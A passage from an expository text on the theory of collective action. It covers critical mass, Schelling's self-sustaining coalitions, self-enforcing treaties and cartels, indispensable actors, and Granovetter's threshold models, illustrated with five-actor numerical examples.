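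| Both | A 26, B 10 | A 15, B 15 |

On the decelerating curve, each does best by paying if the other doesn't and refusing if the other does. On the accelerating curve, each does best by doing the same as the other. A public promise by A to pay therefore gives B a reason to pay on the accelerating curve and a reason to keep its money on the decelerating one.

Oliver and Marwell concluded that there are no general principles of collective action. A theorist has to specify the kind of good and how people contribute to it before asking whether size or inequality helps, and even small assumptions can reverse the answer. In their own models, unequal resources generally help because members can give part of what they have, so a rich person with moderate interest gives something. In many models that require people to give everything or nothing, that person gives nothing and unequal resources hurt.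 Oliver and Marwell thought partial contributions were more common. That is probably true of money, but a government can only sign a treaty or not sign it.

### Contributions that cannot replace each other

Critical-mass models usually treat contributions as interchangeable, so a dollar from the developer counts the same as a dollar from Jones. Struben and Lee (2018), in *Collective Action, Networks, and Critical Mass for Market Formation*, dropped this assumption in studying the creation of new markets, which often requires different resources from different actors. In their formal model, an unequal distribution of resources makes collective action problems worse when the resources are imperfect substitutes. Lee, Struben and Bingham (2018), in *Collective action and market formation*, list substitutability as one of the main influences on such problems, along with the returns people expect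 from contributing and whether they can exclude others from the benefits.

Inequality could become a handicap when a good requires different kinds of resources. A market for electric cars needs vehicles, charging stations and safety standards, and a carmaker with ten times its rivals' money can't issue a standard. If the five actors' good depends on a patent that only D owns, A's 40 is not enough to secure the good without D, who receives only 10 percent of the benefit. Someone who knew only each actor's interest and total resources would miss D's importance.

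### Later tests

Oliver and Marwell acknowledged in 2001 that the theory lacked detailed empirical support. They still held that small groups are often at the core of collective action, but had found little evidence that people solve the problem with explicit all-or-none contracts. Research suggested that people rely more on signals and on considering how their actions would influence others.

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann's work on the 1989–91 protests in Leipzig, East Germany, challenged the idea that the most interested people are crucial at the start. She combined data on the protests' timing and size with opinion surveys, and argued that protest accelerated when moderates joined early. Oliver and Marwell took the objection seriously, but replied that she had used her model to interpret the data rather than testing the model directly.

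They also describe a laboratory experiment by Thorn and Connolly in which players managed a country's farm output and could pay to share information through a common database. Contributions fell when the information was more useful to some players than to others, and group size had no effect. The experiment used a linear production function, and without side payments nobody gained by contributing, so it did not test the cases in which critical-mass theory expects inequality to help.

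Production functions are hard to observe. Robbins, Matsueda and Pfaff (2020), in *Mapping the Production and Mobilization Functions of Collective Action*, asked 880 undergraduates to rate a hypothetical student protest and say whether they would take part. On average, both the effect students expected from further participation and their own willingness to join followed decelerating curves. When the researchers grouped the students by the shape of their answers, most groups had decelerating curves and a minority had linear or nearly flat ones. These results fit poorly with the suggestion by Oliver and colleagues that accelerating functions lie behind demonstrations and revolutions. But people act on what they believe about a protest, and the students may have pictured one that was already under way, past the stage when early contributions achieve little.

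A field experiment reported in Sociological Science provides some direct evidence that early contributions attract later ones. Researchers posted 400 closely matched petitions on a website and gave them different numbers of initial signatures. Petitions that started with more signatures attracted more new ones, although the effect was small. Signing a petition takes very little effort, so this is a weak test of a theory in which the critical mass matters most when start-up costs are high.

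## Schelling's smallest self-sustaining coalition

In a prisoner's dilemma, each member does better by not contributing, however many others contribute, although all of them would be better off if everyone did. The economist Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, asked how large a subgroup would have to be for its members to gain by contributing anyway. An ice hockey player had told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he did not wear one because the other players did not. He thought that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

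### The many-person prisoner's dilemma

In Schelling's model, n people face the same choice, to contribute or not, with the same payoffs. Each does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. Each also gains when one more of the others contributes, whether or not they contribute themselves. For some number k greater than 1, contributors are better off than if nobody had contributed when there are at least k of them, but not when there are fewer. Schelling called a coalition of at least k contributors viable, because its members gain by contributing together even if nobody else does.

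Suppose there are five identical actors. Each contribution gives every actor, including the contributor, a benefit of 1 and costs the contributor 2.5. If m actors contribute, each contributor ends up with m − 2.5 and each of the others with m.

| Contributors | Each contributor | Each non-contributor | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
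| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 12.5 |

An actor that contributes pays 2.5 and gets 1 back from its own contribution, so it is 1.5 worse off than if it had stayed out, whatever the others do. If two actors contribute, each loses 0.5. If three contribute, each gains 0.5, so k, the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain, is 3. The two outsiders then earn 3 each, six times as much as each member.

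Adding people to the group does not always change k, the size of the smallest self-sustaining coalition. If shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, outsiders who use the light take nothing from them, so k stays the same however many outsiders there are. But whalers who limit their catch gain nothing if enough others hunt freely, so the number who stay outside matters. Schelling also imagined a harbour that clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once, where owners can agree to sail only a third of the time. If the number of owners grows from 100 to 120, k rises from 90 to 120, which means every owner has to take part.

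### Gaining together and holding together

A viable coalition may still collapse. If one of the three members stopped contributing and the other two carried on, the one that left would earn 2 instead of 0.5. But the other two would then each lose 0.5, so they would do better to stop too, leaving the first with nothing. The coalition therefore holds as long as each member expects the others to stop if it leaves.

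In a coalition of four, each member earns 1.5, but if one leaves, it earns 3 and the remaining three still gain by carrying on. So a fourth member would rather leave, and no outsider wants to join a coalition of three. If all five contribute, each earns 2.5 but could earn at least 3 by leaving, even if a second member also left. The group would earn 12.5 if everyone contributed, but it earns only 7.5 with the coalition of three that holds together.

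Outsiders can sometimes form a second coalition. The two outsiders here have no reason to, since each would earn 2.5 if both contributed and 3 if both stayed out. If there were six actors, the three outsiders could raise their earnings from 3 to 3.5 each by contributing together, and two coalitions of three would include everyone. But if the first coalition had four members, the remaining two would earn 4 each by staying out and only 3.5 by contributing. Schelling concluded that a coalition can be too large, because it may leave outsiders with no reason to organise.

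### The same test for cartels and treaties

Economists call a coalition stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed this test for price cartels in 1983. In their model, the cartel sets the price and other firms sell as much as they like at that price. A firm thinking of leaving must weigh the freedom to sell more against the lower price that a smaller cartel would set.

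Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties, which have to enforce themselves because no outside authority can make a state keep its promises. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of his approach using the same two-sided test. Ten identical countries reduce a shared pollutant. If country i cuts its own pollution by q and all countries together cut theirs by Q, its net benefit is

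wQ − cq²/2

where w is the value of each unit of reduction to each country, and c determines how quickly costs rise. A country outside the treaty considers only its own benefit and cuts pollution by w/c. Signatories maximise their joint benefit, so with s signatories each cuts s times as much. The table uses w = 10 and c = 0.25.

| Signatories | Each signatory | Each outsider | All ten countries |
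|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country that leaves a treaty of three gets 4,600, the same as it got as a member. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The stable treaty therefore has three members, and it achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain from cooperation.

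When one of three signatories leaves, the other two each reduce their cuts from 120 to 80. They would do this even if they had no wish to punish the country that left, because each now takes account of the benefit to two countries instead of three. The same behaviour therefore credibly punishes leaving and rewards joining.

Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. But Barrett found that when many countries share the problem, a large treaty can last only if full cooperation would achieve very little more than the countries would achieve separately. If one of many members leaves, the others lose little and have reason to cut their own contributions only slightly. That is not enough to deter a country with much to gain from leaving.

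This result is less pessimistic for small groups. With five countries instead of ten, the formula still gives a treaty of three, but those three achieve 45 percent of the possible gain. The example leaves open which countries will sign, since each would rather be one of the outsiders. The FAO paper suggests that differences between countries may help, because some gain more than others from joining, but those differences can also produce several stable treaties instead of one.

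### Which coalitions are viable when the actors are unequal

Five actors, A to E, gain 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 respectively from a good that they either get in full or not at all. A coalition is viable if its members' combined gain exceeds the cost, because they can then divide the cost so that each comes out ahead. The table lists the smallest viable coalitions at two costs, meaning those that would stop being viable if any member left.

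| Cost | Coalition | Combined gain | Left after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | A, B | 70 | 8 |
| 62 | A, C, D | 70 | 8 |
| 62 | A, C, E | 65 | 3 |
| 52 | A, B | 70 | 18 |
| 52 | A, C | 60 | 8 |
| 52 | A, D | 55 | 3 |
| 52 | B, C, D, E | 55 | 3 |

At either cost, two actors can be enough, so a simple count gives a k of 2. But at a cost of 62, only one of the ten possible pairs is viable. A is also indispensable, meaning that no coalition is viable without it, even one that includes all four other actors. At a cost of 52, B, C, D and E can just cover the cost without A, but they would have only 3 left to share, while A would receive 45 without contributing.

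If one member leaves any coalition in the table, the rest can no longer cover the cost and come out ahead. The coalition holds together if they would then stop paying. But if C joins A and B at a cost of 62, C can leave again without endangering the good. B would like A, C and D to pay, while C and D would like A and B to pay. The gains and the cost don't determine which of these coalitions will form.

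Schelling's model can accommodate some inequality. He pointed out that someone who has twice the effect on others, and is affected twice as much by them, is equivalent to two people. If we count each 5 of gain as one unit, the five actors have 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1 units, and a viable coalition needs 13 units if the cost is 62, or 11 if it is 52. This weighted count gives exactly the coalitions in the table. But unlike nine separate people, A's nine units all join or leave together. The weights also assume that each actor's resources match its gain.

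Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, used similar weights for an imaginary military alliance. Big Atlantis is twice the size of each of its two allies, so its contribution counts double. Hovi assumed that Big Atlantis would still contribute if one ally did, while each ally would contribute only if nobody else did. In the only equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody gains by changing course alone), Big Atlantis contributes and its allies don't. He acknowledged that the assumption about Big Atlantis was not the only possible one. If one ally's contribution led Big Atlantis to stop, there would also be equilibria in which a small ally contributed alone.

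### Whether cooperation needs a dominant state

In the 1970s, some international relations scholars argued that free trade was a collective good whose reliable supply required something like a privileged group. One dominant state, or hegemon, had to gain enough from free trade to be willing to provide it. This view, known as hegemonic stability theory, implied that cooperation would suffer as the hegemon declined.

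Duncan Snidal challenged that conclusion in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). A few large states might together gain enough from the good to provide it, even if none would do so alone. Such a k-group could take over from a declining hegemon.

When the five actors' good costs 40, A pays for it alone. Suppose A's gain falls to 35 and B's rises to 35. Neither will then pay alone, but if they split the cost, each nets 15. The group gets the same good, and A no longer pays the whole cost. If the amount of the good can vary, the group may get more of it, because two states sharing the cost will buy more than one state acting alone. Snidal argued that a hegemon's decline could benefit the group in this way.

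Hovi and Rasch's *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (1986) accepts that cooperation could survive a hegemon's decline, but rejects Snidal's defence of the idea as ill-founded and offers a different model. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* replies that the theory's critics overstated their case, because each state's best choice still depends on what the others do. The example partly supports both sides, since A and B can provide the good without a hegemon but now need at least a tacit understanding. Snidal's argument is therefore a strong reply to the claim that cooperation requires a hegemon, but a weaker basis for predicting that cooperation will continue without one.

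### How many must commit, and how many can defect

The members of a viable coalition gain as a group, but each may still prefer to leave. Kalai and Kalai (2023), in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, measured individual incentives instead. They defined the critical mass as the smallest number of players who must participate for participation to be everyone's best choice, whatever the remaining players do. Oliver and colleagues had used the term for the contributors themselves. The total number of players minus the critical mass is the resilience, the number who can defect without giving anyone else a reason to defect.

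In one of the Kalais' examples, twelve passengers can each take a taxi for $100 or share a van that costs $180 in total. One person alone in the van would pay $180, but two would pay $90 each. Their index is therefore 2, and the resilience is 10. The van company can get everyone on board by promising one passenger to cover anything above $50. The other eleven then have reason to join, each passenger pays $15, and the company never has to pay out. If the van costs $1,000, the index rises to 10, and the company would need to make this promise to nine passengers instead of one.

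No such promise would work in Schelling's dilemma, where each actor does best by staying out even if everyone else contributes. The Kalais assign an index of n + 1 to any arrangement that individual incentives can't support even when all n actors participate. For the five identical actors, k is 3 but the index for universal contribution is 6, because contributing is worthwhile for three actors as a coalition but each would still do better by staying out.

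The index also counts all players equally. In another example, a chip producer and its customers all use one type of chip, and each customer wants to match the producer. The resilience is zero because the producer could give every customer a reason to switch too by switching, although a single customer who switched would not affect anyone else's choice. If there are three producers and each customer wants to match as many of them as possible, the resilience rises to one. A low score is a useful warning that a single defection could be enough, but it does not show whose defection would matter. Kalai and Kalai left giving players different weights to future research.

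### Whether members can credibly threaten to stop

A coalition of exactly k members can believably threaten to stop cooperating if anyone leaves, because the remaining members would lose by carrying on. The threat is less believable in a larger coalition. If one of four identical members left, the other three would each have to give up 0.5 to carry out the threat.

Schelling noted that a coalition could also threaten to disband unless outsiders joined. With three members and two outsiders, a successful threat would raise each member's earnings from 0.5 to 2.5. Each outsider would lose 0.5 by joining but 3 if the coalition disbanded, so the outsiders should join if they believe the threat. If they refuse, however, the members do better to keep the coalition together.

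Repetition makes threats more useful because members can respond in each round to what others did in the previous one. *The Possibility of Cooperation* (Taylor 1987) considers members who contribute in each round only if enough others contributed in the round before. A subgroup can last if each member insists on contributions from all the others. If every member would tolerate one absence, any one of them could stop contributing without causing the others to stop.

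Members must also care enough about the future. In the coalition of three identical actors, a member who leaves gets 2 once and then nothing, while a member who stays gets 0.5 in every round. Taylor's condition implies that staying is at least as good only if members value a payoff in the next round at 75 percent or more of the same payoff now. The threshold falls to 50 percent for a coalition of four and 37.5 percent for all five. If everyone believes that one departure would end cooperation for good, the largest coalition is therefore the easiest to sustain, whereas in the one-off case only the coalition of three was stable.

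Taylor thought a threat to stop contributing forever was less plausible than a threat to stop for a limited time. But a short stop may not deter anyone. If a payoff in the next round is worth 90 percent of the same payoff now, the coalition of three has to stop for four rounds before a member's loss outweighs the 1.5 it gains by not contributing once. All three earn nothing during those rounds, so they would all gain by agreeing to forgive the offence and start again. In his second model, Barrett addressed this problem by allowing only punishments that the parties would not want to renegotiate. He again found that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

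Any three of the five identical actors could provide the good, and each would prefer that three others do it. Taylor observed that this gives each actor an incentive, before a coalition forms, to commit itself publicly to staying out. Some writers expected a chaotic scramble to make such commitments, but Taylor replied that nothing in the model supported that prediction. Actors that are cautious enough might contribute rather than risk losing the good.

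The timing of payments also matters. Suppose A and B agree to pay 40 and 22 towards the good that costs 62. If B refuses before A has paid, A can credibly refuse too, because the good is worth only 45 to it. But if A has already spent its 40 and can't get it back, it would rather pay the remaining 22 than lose the good, so B can leave the whole bill to A. An all-or-none contract protects A by refunding its payment if B doesn't pay. A treaty can offer similar protection by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it, as the ozone treaty did.

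A threat to stop contributing is also hard to believe when the actor making it would gain by contributing alone. In 1986, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait announced that they would help keep oil prices up only if other exporters did too. Hovi pointed out that if the other exporters believed this, each one's participation would become decisive, giving countries such as Norway a reason to join. But he also observed that Saudi Arabia had carried most of the burden of OPEC's production cuts since the organisation began, which gave the others some reason to expect it would do so again.

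## How one large actor can block a collective good

Olson called a tax cut won by an industry's lobby an inclusive good, because a firm that never paid its dues can benefit without reducing what the members save. He called the higher price an industry gets by holding back output an exclusive good. Buyers will take only so much at that price, so the benefit has a fixed size, and a firm that keeps producing takes sales from the firms that cut back.

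This difference affects how a group treats newcomers. A lobby usually welcomes them because they help pay its costs, whereas a seller would like all its rivals to leave the market. Olson saw both attitudes in labour unions, which appeal to working-class solidarity while their apprenticeship rules keep workers out of some trades. The same firms or workers can therefore be an inclusive group for one purpose and an exclusive group for another.

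### When a firm will hold back its own output

Olson's rule that a firm cuts output alone only if its market share is at least the elasticity of demand follows from a short calculation. He assumed that production costs nothing, so a firm's profit is its price p times its sales s. If the firm raises the price slightly, by dp, its profit changes by

s dp + p ds

The first term is what it gains on the units it still sells. The second is what it loses by selling fewer, since ds is negative. If S is the whole industry's sales and E the elasticity of demand, a price rise of dp reduces those sales by E × S × dp/p. Olson also assumed that the other firms do not change their output, so this firm has to make the entire cut. With F as its market share, s/S, the change in its profit becomes

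S (F − E) dp

The firm gains from a higher price as long as F is greater than E, and it stops cutting when the two are equal.

If the elasticity is 1/4, a firm with a quarter of all sales is at that point and has no reason to change its output. If a thousand equal firms share the same market, one that cuts its output by a tenth raises the price by 0.04 percent and loses almost a tenth of its revenue. Each firm does better by expanding, and Olson concluded that an industry with that many firms makes no profit in equilibrium.

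### Outsiders who expand

The derivation holds the other firms' output constant, but a higher price gives them a reason to produce more. Olson argued that if the participants kept defending the price, a single outsider could expand its output until they sold nothing. Sellers who want to raise the price therefore often need every firm to take part.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, worked out how many firms have to join before limiting output is profitable for them. They assumed identical firms with constant unit costs and a straight-line demand curve. Some of the firms merge or form a cartel and choose their output jointly, while the rest act independently. The group and each remaining firm choose their most profitable output given what the others produce. The table applies this model to five firms, with profits scaled so that each firm earns 100 when all act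 independently.

| Firms in the cartel | Each participant | Each outsider | All five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 500 |
| 2 | 72 | 144 | 576 |
| 3 | 75 | 225 | 675 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 800 |
| 5 | 180 | – | 900 |

When four of the five firms join the cartel, they cut their combined output from 40 to 20, and the fifth raises its own from 10 to 20. The margin between price and cost doubles, but the four earn only as much as before, while the outsider earns four times as much. Five is the most favourable number of firms for a partial cartel. In an industry of any other size, more than 80 percent of the firms must join for the members to earn as much as before, and in a large enough industry even 98 percent may not be enough.

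These percentages depend on the assumption that the cartel does not anticipate how outsiders will respond. If the four could commit to an output before the fifth chose its own, they would produce 30 instead of 20. The fifth would then produce 15, and each of the four would earn 112.5. Salant and colleagues noted that a merged firm that commits first never loses from the merger. The outsider would earn 225, twice as much as each participant, so every firm would still prefer to be the outsider.

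A single outsider is also less of a threat if its costs rise steeply as it expands. Suppose the fifth firm's plant can't produce more than 10. The other four then do best by cutting their combined output to 25, and each earns 156.25, compared with the 180 it would have earned if the fifth firm had joined. The fifth firm earns 250. Olson's qualification applies here, because the holdout no longer destroys the agreement but still reduces the other firms' profits. When capacity limits expansion in this way, a large outsider can do more damage than a small one.

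Such limits may not last. In the 1920s, British colonies restricted rubber exports under the Stevenson scheme, which was built around a London price of 1 shilling 3 pence a pound (*A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*). The Dutch refused to join, although British estates that produced 25 to 30 percent of the Dutch East Indies' rubber followed the limits voluntarily. When an MP asked whether the policy was helping Dutch growers to expand at British expense, the Colonial Secretary, Leo Amery, conceded that steadier prices must benefit growers outside the scheme but saw no reason to expect long-run harm to British interests (Hansard, *rubber output restriction*). In July 1925, he reported that both the planted area and the output of the Dutch East Indies had grown (Hansard, 1925).

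New rubber trees take years to yield, so outsiders could not replace the missing exports at once. But the price rose from 1 shilling 6 pence in January 1925 to 4 shillings 8 pence in June, and according to the same survey, local growers in the Dutch East Indies planted a very large amount of rubber between 1925 and 1927. Britain ended the restrictions in November 1928. A new type of tyre that needed more rubber was also becoming popular, so the scheme was not the only reason for the high price.

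### Holdouts

When an agreement needs everyone, any one member can demand a large share of the gain in return for joining. In the table, four firms have a total of 400 without the fifth, and all five have 900. The fifth can therefore ask for almost 500, instead of an equal share of 180, and still leave the others slightly better off than they would be without it. But each of the other four can make the same demand, and the firms can't meet all five. Olson compared this to a rule requiring unanimous decisions. He expected it to produce a lot of bargaining and make agreement less likely, even though everyone could gain from agreeing.

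Olson raised the same objection when a critic suggested that a large organisation could ask its members for pledges and stop providing the good unless practically everyone made one. He replied that each member would still leave the cost to others if the organisation did not need every pledge, and could hold out for a bribe if it did.

The all-or-none contracts in critical-mass theory carry this risk too, because any party can block them by refusing to sign. If a contract instead takes effect once it has raised a set sum, no matter who pays, members the group could do without can't block it.

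### Indispensable actors

With inclusive goods, the group can usually do without some of its members. Olson thought it would need all of them only if the good was barely worth its cost. But in an unequal group, one member can be indispensable even when the good is worth much more than it costs.

For example, if the five actors' good costs 62, A would lose 17 by paying for it alone. But no coalition is viable without A, because the other four actors' combined benefit is 7 less than the cost. The group as a whole would make a substantial net gain of 38.

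The general condition resembles Olson's rule for a member who will pay alone, F > C/V, where F is again the benefit share rather than the market share. The others have a combined share of 1 − F. They can't do without the member if that share is no greater than C/V, or

F ≥ 1 − C/V

If the good costs 62, an actor needs more than 62 percent of the benefit to carry it alone, but only 38 percent to block it. The table applies both conditions to the five actors at different costs.

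| Cost | Would gain by paying alone | Indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A, B | nobody |
| 40 | A | nobody |
| 50 | nobody | nobody |
| 62 | nobody | A |
| 80 | nobody | A, B |
| 96 | nobody | all five |

As the good becomes more expensive, actors lose the ability to carry it and gain the ability to block it. A never has both abilities at the same cost. An actor with 60 percent of the benefit would have both at any cost from 40 to just under 60, so the outcome would depend on that actor alone.

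A can use its position to bargain. If the good costs 62, A might pay as little as 7, because the others would still break even if they paid the remaining 55. But A might also end up paying almost 45, because it would rather do that than go without the good. B is in a weaker position, since A can turn to C and D instead. B still has some leverage, because without it the remaining four would have only 13 left to share after covering the cost.

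A firm that refuses to join a cartel profits as long as the others keep the cartel going, whereas A gets nothing if it refuses to contribute and the good is not provided. A therefore has reason to hold out for better terms, but no reason to stay out permanently unless it would lose something from the good itself. The calculation leaves out resources, so it would not show that an actor like D could block the good by holding the only patent for it.

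### Sum, best effort and weakest effort

The examples so far assume that contributions add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some collective goods depend instead on the largest or smallest single effort. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three possibilities with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work everyone puts into it. If attackers will cross at the lowest point, only the least effort matters. If the city has several walls and needs just one to hold, only the highest wall matters.

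Suppose actors A to E put in efforts of 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1, in proportion to their gains. The table shows how much of the good they get if everyone takes part, and if A or E does nothing.

| Who does nothing | Sum of efforts | Best effort | Weakest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| A | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| E | 19 | 9 | 0 |

Losing A nearly halves the sum, while losing E hardly changes it. With a best-effort good, A can carry the group, and no actor can block the good as long as another can succeed. With a weakest-effort good, no actor can carry the group, E can block the good as completely as A can, and A's effort beyond the first unit achieves nothing.

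Varian predicted how much each actor will do by comparing the value v it places on success with its cost c per unit of effort. When efforts add up, the actor with the highest ratio of v to c does all the work and the others free ride. That actor may not be the one with the lowest cost. If A values success at 45 and pays 3 per unit, while E values it at 5 and pays 1, their ratios are 15 and 5. A therefore does the work, although E could do it at a third of the cost. The same actor does all the work when only the best effort counts.

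The order of moves can change this. If A chooses first, it may do nothing and leave E to provide the smaller amount that E wants for itself, though A will still do the work if it cares much more about the outcome than E does. If E chooses first, it does nothing, and A then provides the larger amount. Varian therefore recommended letting the actor with the lower ratio go first to get the most effort.

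When the weakest effort decides the outcome, the actor with the lowest ratio sets the limit, because nobody gains by doing more than that actor will. A large producer that wants the good may have the lowest ratio, even if others would gain less, because it would have to give up a profitable business. The others can't make up for its inaction by doing more themselves, though they might pay it to do more. The group can also end up below the limit if everyone expects the others to do nothing, because then nobody has a reason to start. Varian found that taking turns solves this problem because each actor can see what the previous one has done.

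Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding when the weakest effort determines the amount of the good and the most when the best effort does. Their experiments, in which subjects moved in sequence, strongly confirmed this. The result need not conflict with Olson's view that needing everyone makes cooperation harder, because the incentives differ. Someone who shirks on a weakest-effort good loses the good along with everyone else, while a firm that stays out of a cartel can sell at the higher price. Olson's other concern, that an indispensable member will demand payment, applies to weakest-effort goods only if the members can bargain before they act.

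Many goods fall between these types. Hirshleifer described a range in which smaller efforts count for more than larger ones. If three actors contribute 2, 4 and 8, the level of the good is 14 when efforts simply add up and 2 when only the weakest counts. If the smallest effort counts in full, the middle one by half and the largest by a quarter, the level is 6. The largest contributor can then compensate for a weak one, but it must add four units to replace each unit missing from the smallest contribution. Arce and Sandler (2001) argue in *Transnational public goods* that such softened versions of the weakest-effort and best-effort types are common in cooperation between countries, with examples including dike building and atmospheric monitoring.

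## Tipping models built for crowds, applied to a handful of actors

Whether an actor can carry or block a good depends on what it gains and what the good costs. Granovetter's threshold model doesn't include either explicitly. It starts from the number of others who must participate before each person will, and uses these thresholds to calculate how far participation will spread.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the next person, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, so only one person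 riots. Newspapers would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

### How thresholds determine the outcome

Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. In the next period, everyone whose threshold has been reached will be rioting, so

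r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

If 60 percent are rioting now and 70 percent have thresholds of 60 percent or less, then 70 percent will riot next. Participation stops growing when F(r) = r, because everyone willing to riot at that level is already doing so.

The average threshold is a poor guide to where this happens. In another of Granovetter's examples, the thresholds of 100 people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot, but if it is just above that, nearly everyone does. Granovetter could explain the jump mathematically but found no obvious sociological reason for it.

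A large supply of willing people is not enough either. If one person has a threshold of 0 and fifty have a threshold of 2, the riot stops at one person. The general requirement is that the first recruit must be willing to join one participant, the second to join two, and so on without a gap (Fontanari, 2026, *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*).

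Granovetter reports a test of the model by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. The model did far better than standard methods when the characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Granovetter urges caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women decided. The method also needs many comparable people and villages, and there are no 18 similar sets of chemical producers from which to estimate thresholds.

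### Who has joined, and how many

Five actors, A to E, would gain 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 respectively from a collective good. If it costs 52, A and B can pay for it on their own, because together they gain 70. C, D and E are a majority, but they gain only 30 together, so they would lose by paying for it. The table shows how many groups of each size could pay for the good and come out ahead.

| Participants | Possible groups | Groups that gain by paying 52 |
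|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The number of actors who have joined determines the outcome only when it is one, four or five. Thresholds expressed as a number of actors are also unstable, because they depend on who has joined. D can gain by joining A alone, but without A it needs B, C and E, so its threshold is one if A has joined and three if A has not.

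A threshold can be a number of participants or a percentage of the group. Two participants are 2 percent of a crowd of 100 but 40 percent of a group of five. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, explain that a percentage makes sense when people who stay out also influence the undecided, and a number makes sense when they don't. Either way, every participant counts the same, so using percentages doesn't solve the problem of unequal actors. Kaminski (2015), in *Schelling Games, Kuran Dominos and Electoral Coalitions*, observes that Schelling's models of large populations leave out individual players and track only the proportion who cooperate, which is reasonable when no single person can noticeably change that proportion.

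Granovetter's model can give some people more weight than others. He considered a man who will riot once half the crowd has joined, and who gives friends twice the weight of strangers. Of the 100 people in the square, 48 are rioting, including 15 of his 20 friends. He counts the rioters as 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. Weighting the five actors by their gains works here as it did in Schelling's model, and D joins once the combined gains of the others who have joined exceed 42. Weighting deals with unequal size but leaves the model's other assumptions in place.

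### Actors who plan, bargain and hide things

People in Granovetter's model respond to what others have already done. At a cost of 52, A would lose 7 by paying alone, so none of the five has a threshold of zero and the model predicts nobody will ever start. But A and B could agree to pay 34 and 18, which would leave them 11 and 7 better off. Strangers in a crowd can rarely make such an agreement, so leaving agreements out of a model of riots does little harm.

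At a cost of 40, the model may be wrong in the opposite direction. A has a threshold of zero, so the model predicts that A will pay immediately. But the other four together gain 55, which is more than the cost, so A may prefer to wait and see whether they will pay instead.

Bargaining also means that an actor's threshold depends on the terms. B gains by joining A if its share of the bill is 20, but not if it is 30. Granovetter recognised that thresholds differ between situations and can change during one, for example when the police arrive, but he assumed that they often stay stable long enough to make the outcome predictable. In a negotiation, the parties may be trying to change the thresholds.

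The model also assumes that once enough others have joined to make joining worthwhile for a person, he will still want to join however many more do. Granovetter's counterexample is a restaurant that diners avoid both when it is nearly empty and when it is too crowded. The assumption also fails for many collective goods. B has reason to pay 18 if A has paid 34, but not if C and D have already covered the rest. Granovetter noted that when people can join at one level of participation and leave at a higher one, the number taking part may never settle.

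Secrecy is also a problem in crowds. If women who use birth control keep it to themselves, many others may be waiting for a level of adoption that their village has already reached. Firms and governments can also lead others to overestimate participation by announcing restraint and carrying on as before. If A only pretends to pay, the others lose their largest contributor, whereas one person who only pretends to riot hardly affects a crowd of 100.

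Granovetter accepted these simplifications because game theory became unmanageable with many different players. A full description of a game lists the payoffs for every combination of choices. If each person has two choices, there are about 10^30 combinations for 100 people and 32 for five. Replacing all those payoffs with one threshold per person therefore simplifies the model greatly for a crowd but only slightly for five actors. Granovetter acknowledged that thresholds, unlike payoffs, don't show whether an outcome is good for anyone.

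### When each actor foresees the next

Some tipping models do include foresight. In *To Join or Not to Join* (Chen and Deb 2016), identical players decide one after another whether to join. Joining is worthwhile only if enough players join in total, and anyone who stays out gets nothing. Players may see how many earlier players have joined, but not which ones.

Full participation and no participation are both equilibria, whatever the players can see. But Chen and Deb showed that the no-participation equilibrium disappears if the players rule out strategies that are never better than another and sometimes worse, and if enough of them are linked in a chain in which each player's decision affects what the next one sees. Suppose there are five players, at least three must join, and everyone sees the running total. A player who sees that two have joined will join too, because three are enough.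 A player who sees that only one has joined can therefore join, expecting the next to follow, and the first player can reason in the same way. In Granovetter's model nobody would join, because players don't look ahead and this group has no instigator willing to act alone.

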